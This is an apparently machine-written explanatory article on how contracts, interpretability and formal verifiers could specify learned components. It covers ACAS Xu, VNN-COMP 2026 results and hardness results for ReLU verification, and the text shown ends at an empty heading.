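# Could interpretability support specifications and contracts for learned software components?

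## What is a software contract, and why do neural networks lack one?

A software contract is a precise statement of what one part of a program requires of its inputs and what it delivers when those requirements hold. Engineers who build safety-critical systems, such as brakes and flight controls, check each part against its own contract, then check that the contracts fit together. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behavior comes from training on data. This component is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with numerical settings, called weights, that training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Training produces these weights but nothing resembling a contract. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, might help to supply one, but how far it can do so is an open question.

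### A contract for an ordinary function

Take a routine that computes how far a car travels before it stops. Its inputs are the speed v, in meters per second, and the deceleration a that the brakes can achieve. School physics gives the answer as v²/(2a), so a car at 20 m/s that sheds 5 m/s every second needs 40 meters. A programmer might attach this contract:

```
{ 0 ≤ v ≤ 60  and  1 ≤ a ≤ 10 }
r ← stopping_distance(v, a)
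{ v²/(2a) ≤ r ≤ v²/(2a) + 1 }
```

The top line is the precondition, which must hold of the inputs. The bottom line is the postcondition, which must then hold of the result. The result here may be up to a meter too long and never too short, because an underestimate is the mistake that kills people. The notation descends from Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, who wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. (Whether Q finishes at all needs a separate argument.)

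An emergency-braking controller might call this routine and apply the brakes when the gap to an obstacle shrinks to r. Whoever writes the controller can ignore the routine's code, because the contract guarantees that r is at least the true stopping distance, so braking at r is early enough. Hoare noted that a proof of the routine can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, and that a programmer may replace the routine with any other that satisfies the same conditions.

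A contract also determines which component is at fault when something fails. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) states that a violated precondition is a bug in the caller and a violated postcondition is a bug in the routine. If the controller passes a deceleration of zero, the bug is in the controller, and the routine doesn't need to be fixed.

Preconditions and postconditions describe the routine from outside. An invariant describes the inside: it is a statement that stays true throughout a computation, or at a fixed point in it, for all allowed inputs. Suppose the programmer had forgotten the formula and simulated the braking in a loop, with u for the current speed and s for the distance covered so far. After every pass,

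s + u²/(2a) = v²/(2a).

The distance covered plus the distance still needed equals the total. For the car above, one second of braking leaves s = 17.5 and u = 15, and 17.5 + 22.5 = 40. After another second, the sum is 30 + 10 = 40. When u reaches zero, the distance still needed is zero, so s equals the total. By Hoare's rule for loops, if a single pass preserves the statement, then any number of passes does, so checking one pass is enough to cover every run of the loop.

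None of this protects the car if the controller has incorrect information about the road. Suppose it passes a = 8, the figure for dry asphalt, on a wet surface where the tires manage only 4. The precondition and postcondition both hold, but the routine returns about 25 meters when the car needs 50. Engineers of physical systems therefore write assume-guarantee contracts, which pair an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about the component when A holds. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, represents both as formulas over a trace, a record of how the system evolves over time. A trace satisfies the contract when A implies G, and the framework defines the probability that a randomly drawn trace does so. Engineers have to check A separately, because a trace on which A is false satisfies the contract automatically. If A fails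 on 99 traces in 100, the probability of satisfying the contract is at least 99 percent whatever the component does.

### The same routine as a trained network

Under Hoare's replacement rule, a team could swap in a neural network that takes v and a and returns a distance, provided the network meets the same contract. The contract stays the same because the inputs still mean speed and deceleration. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses this form for network specifications. One of its examples is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which takes measurements such as distance, angle and speed and scores each possible maneuver, with the lowest score indicating the best choice. If the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the network's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1500. That condition came from engineers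 rather than from training. The engineers who designed the avoidance software formulated the nine original properties, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025).

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property for every input in a stated set, or to find a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives the usual two criteria. A verifier is sound if every proof and every counterexample it returns is genuine. It is complete if it returns one or the other, for any network, in finite time. A verifier that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, for example, is sound but incomplete. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two units both copy x, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but this verifier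 bounds each unit between 0 and 1 and therefore the output between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) states that state-of-the-art verifiers are incomplete in general, so a failed proof is not by itself evidence of a fault.

So a network with meaningful inputs can have a contract if a person writes it, but it still loses the invariant. The loop had variables for speed and distance, so a reviewer could compare each line with the physics. The network has unnamed activations and weights, and Singh and colleagues observe that its individual neurons, unlike the variables in a program, carry no semantic meaning. Looking for larger parts does not obviously help. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that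 single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that a network's architectural components do not match the natural divisions of its computation. Hoare's opening claim, that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal everything it will do, still holds because a network is a program too. But the text no longer records what anyone intended, and a reviewer cannot spot a mistake by looking at the weights.

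When the network's input is a camera image instead of two numbers, we also lose the precondition. "If a pedestrian is in view, brake" is easy to write in English, but the formal version needs an expression over pixel values that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that writing a proper specification over such inputs is no easier than programming the solution directly, and anyone who could do that would have little use for the network. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a logical condition that defines "pedestrian" in terms of legs, torso, arms and head, but each of these then needs its own definition. Even choosing the noun is difficult. In the pedestrian example of the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), "person" fits the intent better than "pedestrian"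 but is very ambiguous, and the white paper ends up treating the dataset itself as part of the specification.

Neural networks lack contracts because people use them for problems that nobody can specify in detail, not because developers are careless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls the freedom from explicit specification a virtue of neural networks, since it suits them to such problems.

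One way around the problem is to write a specification that doesn't use the word "pedestrian". Local robustness, for example, requires the network to assign the same label to a chosen image c and every image whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This property is easy to write down and covers infinitely many images, but they are all near copies of c, and if a robust network mislabels c, it mislabels the copies too. Engineers would prefer a specification that covers every image the system will receive on the road, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases that set has no precise mathematical definition.

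Another way is to write the contract at the boundary between the network and the rest of the system. Because safety requirements concern objects and their relations, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a pedestrian detector should output, along with its label, the supporting evidence, an uncertainty estimate, where and for how long the detection is valid, and the operating conditions under which it ought to be reliable. They note that such a specification documents assumptions and expectations but is not a guarantee on its own. Even this documentation would be an advance, because authors rarely state what they assume about the neural network, according to *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of published guarantees for systems that combine software and physical machinery. As a result,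 when a guarantee fails, it is unclear whether the network was responsible.

### What it should do, what it does, and how

Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that learned to identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Suppose the requirement was to output "fish" exactly when a fish is in the picture. Such a network would do well on a test set full of photos from fishing trips, but it might fail on a photo of a fish lying on ice at a market.

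That case raises three separate questions. The first is what the network should do. A specification states this, and the people who write it ultimately decide it, though the specification may fail to capture their intention. The second is what the network does. Tests show this for the inputs that somebody tried, and a verifier, when it succeeds, establishes it for every input in a stated set. The third is how the network does it, such as whether it relies on fins or fingers, and this is the question that interpretability addresses.

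Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A network can pass every test, or have a property proved about it, while working in a way no engineer would accept. Singh and colleagues describe a method for examining which internal features a robustness proof depends on, and for conventionally trained networks those features tracked spurious parts of the image. Conversely, finding that a network relies on fingers does not show that it shouldn't, because that judgment depends on having a requirement to compare against. Interpretability is therefore unlikely to establish what a network is intended to do. It might supply names for internal quantities and statements about them that hold across many inputs, both of which were lost with the loop.

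### The vocabulary of interpretability

An activation is the value an internal unit outputs for a given input. The unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. This is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). On the input (2, 1), the total is 2, so the unit is on. On (0, 1), the total is −2, so the activation is 0 and the unit is off. Once the on-or-off state of every ReLU in such a network is fixed, only linear arithmetic remains, which solvers handle well, but there can be too many combinations of states to check one by one.

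A layer is a group of units that compute their activations from the previous layer's output. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector of numbers, and these vectors together form the residual stream. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) summarizes a transformer block as two additions to that stream, H′ = H + Attn(H) followed by H″ = H′ + MLP(H′). The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately.

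Attention, the other sublayer, moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies a query vector by the key vectors of the tokens it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the tokens' value vectors in those proportions. This matters for verification because attention multiplies variables by one another, as *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) explains, whereas a ReLU layer only multiplies variables by fixed weights.

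A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property of the input from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might use a few thousand images labeled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" to fit a rule of the form w·h + b > 0, where h is the vector of activations at some layer. A machine can evaluate this condition, which makes probes appealing for writing contracts, but a probe establishes only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output, and recommend treating its result as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the network.

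A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that a researcher proposes as the source of one behavior. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and its edges show which components read what others have written to the residual stream. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task in which the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. Circuits from the same model often differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, so finding one circuit does not show that it is the only correct description of the mechanism.

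Ablation means removing a part's contribution to see what depends on it. The researcher can set the part's output to zero, to its average, or to a value taken from another input. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit tests the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it agrees with the full network. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *CircuitKIT* that changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods.

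Patching repeats a run of the model with one component's activation replaced by its activation from a different run. For the copying task, a clean run would use the prompt above, and a corrupt run would use a version in which the earlier sequence no longer shows what follows C. If putting the corrupt activation into the clean run disrupts the behavior, the component was necessary for it in that setting. If putting the clean activation into the corrupt run restores the behavior, the component was sufficient for it there.

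### From a finding to a condition

"This circuit closes quotation marks" is a typical interpretability finding, but no tool can check it as stated. Somani's checkable version states that for each of 1,280 listed prompts, the circuit picks the same quotation mark as a short reference program. The comparison uses only the model's scores for a single and a double quotation mark, and the contribution of every deleted edge is set to zero. Somani proved the claim for a circuit in a model specially modified for the purpose, and the proof does not cover prompts outside the list.

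Ladner and Althoff take a similar approach to a different kind of finding. Researchers often read a language model's features off a stand-in, a more interpretable network trained to imitate one of the model's layers, and they usually check the imitation only on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff instead ask for a number δ such that, for every activation vector in a stated set, each coordinate of the stand-in's output is within δ of the real layer's. A verifier can try to prove such a bound, but it can't do the same for a claim like "this feature means pathogen".

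Standard tools are not yet set up for statements about a network's internals. VNN-LIB, the common query language for neural network verifiers, could not express a property of a hidden neuron when Cordeiro and colleagues surveyed it. A larger problem than the format is whether a finding about the internals can be written as a condition that a tool can check, over a declared domain of inputs, and with a certificate, either a proof or a statistical test with a stated error rate.

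## What can neural network verifiers prove today?

For a network f with precondition P and postcondition Q, a verifier has to settle whether every input that satisfies P gives an output that satisfies Q, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

Most tools describe the unsafe outputs, meaning those that violate Q, and search for an input that satisfies P and produces one of them. Such an input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. A proof that no counterexample exists establishes the property.

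### Case splits, bounds, and the two combined

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). Suppose we want to prove that h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and that h₁ − h₂ − x is at most 0. Both are true because at most one unit is on for any input, so h₁ + h₂ is the absolute value of x and h₁ − h₂ is x. The difficulty is getting a tool to prove these bounds without being told that at most one unit is on.

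The exact method splits the proof into cases. When x ≥ 0, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so h₁ − h₂ − x = 0. When x ≤ 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so the expression is again 0, which completes the proof. But a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so this method alone works only for very small networks.

Bound propagation computes a range for each quantity instead of checking the cases. Plain intervals ignore that both units depend on the same x, so they show only that h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, which is too weak to prove the first claim.

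A linear relaxation keeps some of that information. Plotted against its input z between −1 and 1, a ReLU is a bent line that stays at 0 until z = 0 and then rises to 1. The smallest region with straight edges that contains it is a triangle:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ (z + 1)/2.

This gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which proves the first claim without a case split.

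The second claim is harder to prove. At x = 0 the triangles allow h₁ = 1/2 and h₂ = 0, although the actual h₁ is 0 there. These values make h₁ − h₂ − x equal 1/2, the highest value the triangles allow anywhere, so the relaxation proves only that the expression is at most 1/2. Replacing the ReLUs with linear constraints gives a sound but incomplete method, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) puts it.

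Solving the full relaxation on a large network is slow, so the fastest tools keep just one upper line and one lower line per unit. They work backward from the output, replacing each unit with one of its lines, until the output lies between two linear functions of the input. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes this backward pass. The tool has some freedom in choosing the lower line. For h₂, the line α(−x) is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, and substituting it gives

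h₁ − h₂ − x ≤ 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x.

The bound over the whole range is 1 with α = 0 or α = 1, but 1/2 with α = 1/2, the same bound the full triangles give. Lines that fit each unit well on its own may not give the tightest bound on the output, so good tools tune the slopes for the property being proved.

Branch and bound combines splitting with bounds. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes an algorithm that keeps a list of input regions still to check. It bounds the output on each region and tries some inputs. If the bound proves the property on a region, the algorithm discards that region. If an input violates the property, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise the algorithm splits the region and repeats. In our example, the first bound, 1/2, is too weak. Splitting at x = 0 leaves two regions on which each ReLU is linear, and the bound on both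 is exactly 0. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that this family of algorithms includes earlier verifiers as special cases.

A tool can split the range of an input, as here, or the on-or-off state of a unit inside the network. The second kind of split adds a constraint that ordinary bound propagation cannot use. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) handles it with a multiplier β. Suppose a branch has x ≤ 0 and the tool needs an upper bound on x. If it ignores the constraint, the bound is 1. But −x is never negative on this branch, so x ≤ x + β(−x) for any β ≥ 0, and choosing β = 1 lowers the bound to 0. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop searching for a better β early and still have a correct, if looser, result.

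### Aircraft collision avoidance, then and now

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). An earlier certification method ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

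*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier of the same name for these networks, at a time when dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and corrects them during the search. The paper's example uses the same two units as above, with h₁ + h₂ as the output, and checks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. It then raises h₁, the input of h₁ and x in turn to match. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting.

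On the real networks, Reluplex split a unit only after five repairs had failed to settle it. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the states of the rest. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) took a related approach, using a linear approximation of the whole network to guide a search over the units' on-or-off states.

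Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The first was the limit of 1500 on the clear-of-conflict score, the network contract given as an example earlier. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total, an average of 2.7 hours each. Reluplex also proved that 42 networks never produce a clear-of-conflict advisory when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

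Two of the failures show that a counterexample can reveal a fault in either the property or the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The team later judged this behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so the property was at fault. Property 8 covers a large vertical separation with a previous advisory of "weak left". Its counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain the network.

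ACAS Xu is now a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results on 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved them all. One of these, PyRAT, proved the first property on each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. Property 6, which requires the network to advise clear of conflict when the other aircraft is far away, took Reluplex 50 hours and another tool, Vibecheck, 8.4 seconds. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, turned out to be false, and the winning tool found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. These times exclude start-up, which added a few seconds. The tools also ran on machines with graphics processors, so the speedup isn't due only to better algorithms.

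### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the field's annual comparison of verifiers. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, which the organizers ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each test instance is a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The regular track had 3,373 instances, drawn from benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. An extended track had another 245.

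A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. A timeout scores zero, and speed within the time limit doesn't count. The organizers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors, tuned slopes, β multipliers and branch and bound. Vibecheck incurred no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

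In total, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94 percent. That figure leans heavily on one set of 1,080 small text-classification queries, all of which it solved. Without them the share is 91 percent, and it varies widely by benchmark, as this selection shows:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
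| Collins remaining life | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| safeNLP (text classification) | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| VGG16 (large image classifier) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| YOLO (reduced object detector) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 92% |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63% |
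| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

These percentages don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own property, because the benchmark designers chose the difficulty. For example, the CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that simple bound propagation can verify. The "challenging certified training" set deliberately includes queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide within 1,000 seconds. That set was drawn from 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers, and α,β-CROWN left only 5 percent of the full collection undecided. But the developers had trained those classifiers to be easy to verify.

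SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry without branching, gives some idea of what branching adds. It looks for a counterexample, tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It solved 46 percent of the regular instances, but on ACAS Xu it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, while the best tools proved them all.

The "proofs" in the table may also include unproven results. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no comparable check when a tool reports that a property holds, so they accept that answer unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. One entry, SobolBox, relies on this rule. It samples inputs, optimizes from the most promising ones and reports that a property holds if all the outputs it reached are safe. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

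On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark also excludes images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample, so a false claim that a property holds could easily go undetected. Ladner and colleagues list having the tools produce proofs as a longer-term goal. For now, relying on a reported success usually means trusting the code that produced it.

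The competition also introduced a new version of the query language VNN-LIB. The old version had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different inputs. It also couldn't express some properties, so people had to build them into the network. For example, one power-grid benchmark needed sines and cosines to compute how far a prediction violated the physical constraints, so this calculation was added to the network as extra layers.

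*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a formal grammar and type system for queries and gives each query a precise meaning. A query can now refer to several networks, or to several runs of one network, and can also refer to hidden layers. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both the old and new formats. The new format lets users state properties of a network's internals, but all the properties in the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe concern only inputs and outputs.

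### What the properties say

Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing, from a window of sensor readings. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. There are three kinds of specification. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 inputs of a recorded case vary by 5 to 40 percent. Monotonicity properties also start from a recorded case, and concern how the estimate responds when readings shift in one direction. If-then properties require the estimate to lie in a given range if certain inputs lie in given ranges.

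The if-then rules look most like the contract for a stopping-distance routine, and they make sense because each input is a physical measurement. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17. But no property requires the estimate to be close to the component's true remaining life. The stopping-distance contract could require the right answer because there is a physical formula for it. Here the developers instead trained a network on degradation data, and its estimates could be consistently too long even if they are proved to change smoothly.

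VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The 18 properties to be verified require its label for an image to stay the same when pixels change, from a single pixel up to all of them. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18, so the number of parameters alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify. But the proofs cover only images nearly identical to the chosen ones.

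The vision transformers are far smaller, at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62 percent of their instances. One has two layers and the other has three, and both have three attention heads per layer. The designers kept them small and replaced one standard component with a simpler one because transformers are difficult to verify. Each property requires the label of a 32-by-32-pixel picture to stay the same under any change of at most 1/255 per pixel value, one step on the usual brightness scale. The networks label only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and robustness proofs do not measure this accuracy.

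### How much of a requirement do they cover?

Most of the image properties in the competition are local robustness properties like these. The allowed change can be extremely small. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter. Singh and colleagues consider global properties, which do not depend on a particular test input, to be stronger but hard to formulate for images and text.

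For software that handles text, a proof can leave out many of the inputs that the requirement covers. Part of safeNLP concerns whether a chatbot recognizes when a user asks if it is human, so that it can disclose that it is a machine. The designers reworded sentences that ask this, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and drew a box around the results for each original sentence. The verifier then checks that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. This covers infinitely many points, but a user might phrase the question in a way that lands outside every box, where the proof doesn't apply.

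Many of the remaining benchmarks require a number to stay within a limit. In one set, that number is the error of a network that predicts where a record sits in a database.

A few properties come closer to a full requirement. The cersyve benchmark concerns safety certificates for control systems, which are functions that mark a region of safe states. The property is that the system satisfies its constraints in that region and never leaves it. The verifier must establish this over the entire bounded state space, not just near examples. The top tools solved all 12 instances. Such a property is possible because the state has only two to six dimensions, each with a known meaning, and because the designers supplied a model of how the system moves.

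ACAS Xu shares the first of these advantages but lacks the second. Engineers could therefore write rules that cover wide regions of the sky. But none of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give a sequence of advisories that ends in a collision. Katz and colleagues left ruling out collisions to future work, which would combine proofs about the advisories with an analysis of the regions where collisions cannot occur.

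## Why does verification not scale to large models?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN did better on VGG16 than on vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Some obstacles are theorems, which engineering can't remove. Others come from current tools' methods or from how people describe the inputs.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

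3-SAT is a standard hard problem in computer science. Its input is a list of m clauses, such as "a or b or not c", each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments. A method counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked fast. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

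A ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT puzzle. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact version with one hidden layer and four units per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not c" becomes 1 − c. If p, q and r are the three values in a clause, that clause adds

⅔ [ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − ⅓)

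to the output. When k of the three values are 1 and the rest are 0, the first part equals k/3, and the last unit subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1. A true clause therefore adds 1/3 and a false clause adds nothing. Values in between don't help. If all three are ½, for example, the clause contributes −1/6. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the output can reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies all m clauses.

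A verifier's proof that the output stays below m/3 shows that the puzzle has no solution, and any counterexample it finds can be rounded to give a solution. A sound and complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Verification is computationally hard even for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) established hardness for networks with one layer and for restricted classes of simple specifications. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also repaired an earlier argument that counterexamples are easy to check. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, so the argument needs a proof that at least one counterexample is short enough to write down. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) showed that verification is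 hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, for any input region with nonzero volume.

Soltanalian tested whether such puzzles require finely tuned weights by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight. This noise doesn't make exact verification fast on average for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The proof uses a stronger known result, that it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles with a full solution from puzzles in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The highest outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30, where m is the number of clauses, and the chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

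These are all worst-case results. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and the competition shows that many are not. Because the problem is NP-complete, there is probably no verifier that is sound, complete and fast on all networks, but one could still be fast on the networks engineers care about.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

Researchers use the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to estimate how slow a method has to be, because NP-completeness alone doesn't determine this. ETH is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

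A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and a simple verifier can check them one by one. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units can have about nᵈ regions, which is 10 billion for 5 inputs and 100 units. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, no method does essentially better than this enumeration.

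In October 2026 the hypothesis turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered it, and the result comes with a formalization in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month.

NP-completeness and Soltanalian's theorem are unaffected because neither depends on ETH. A running time such as 2^√n would refute ETH and still be far from polynomial. The argument that enumeration is essentially optimal does depend on ETH, so it no longer works, and neither does any other argument that verification must take exponential time because 3-SAT does. Enumeration may still be the best possible method, though. Under a separate assumption, Froese and colleagues also show that the power of n in the running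 time must grow with the number of inputs, even for networks with few inputs.

None of this gives engineers a faster verifier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

### Errors that build up with depth

Exact verification is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, any sound method that always runs in polynomial time must fail to prove some true properties. How often it fails on real networks depends on how quickly its bounds loosen from layer to layer.

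Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of loose interval bounds. Two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a layer outputs their sum and their difference, each between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds those two outputs, the result is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Plain interval arithmetic doesn't track the relationship between the sum and the difference, so it gives −4 to 4. With 20 stacked sum-and-difference layers, the true range is ±1,024, but the interval bound is ±1,048,576.

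Linear bounds get this example exactly right because they keep track of the original inputs. They still lose precision at every ReLU that could be either on or off, and later layers can amplify the error. They also need more memory, since a tool has to store large matrices of coefficients as well as the network's weights.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to relieve the memory problem by splitting α,β-CROWN's calculations across two GPUs. Their largest test network had a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and about a billion weights. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But to limit communication between the GPUs, this version falls back on plain intervals for some units in the middle of deeper networks. On classifiers of handwritten digits, the bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly for the shallowest network. They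 differed by up to 5.6 on a deeper network and by up to 792 on the deepest, which was only three times as deep as the shallowest. All the bounds were still sound, but the loosest were too loose to prove much.

Splitting only the storage of the weights avoids this problem. It gave bit-for-bit identical bounds and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. But it saved almost no memory once the tool began to branch, because the tuned slopes then take up most of the memory. In one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes occupied about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report memory use but not run times. Their method helps a larger network fit on the hardware, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases to check.

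Another shortcut is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change in its input and multiply the results. If each of 24 layers can at most double a change, the whole network can magnify it by at most 2²⁴, or about 17 million, which is a valid bound but too large to be useful. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a transformer to have a small bound of this kind reduces accuracy, because it suppresses the sharp changes in attention that the model relies on.

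### Attention, softmax and normalization

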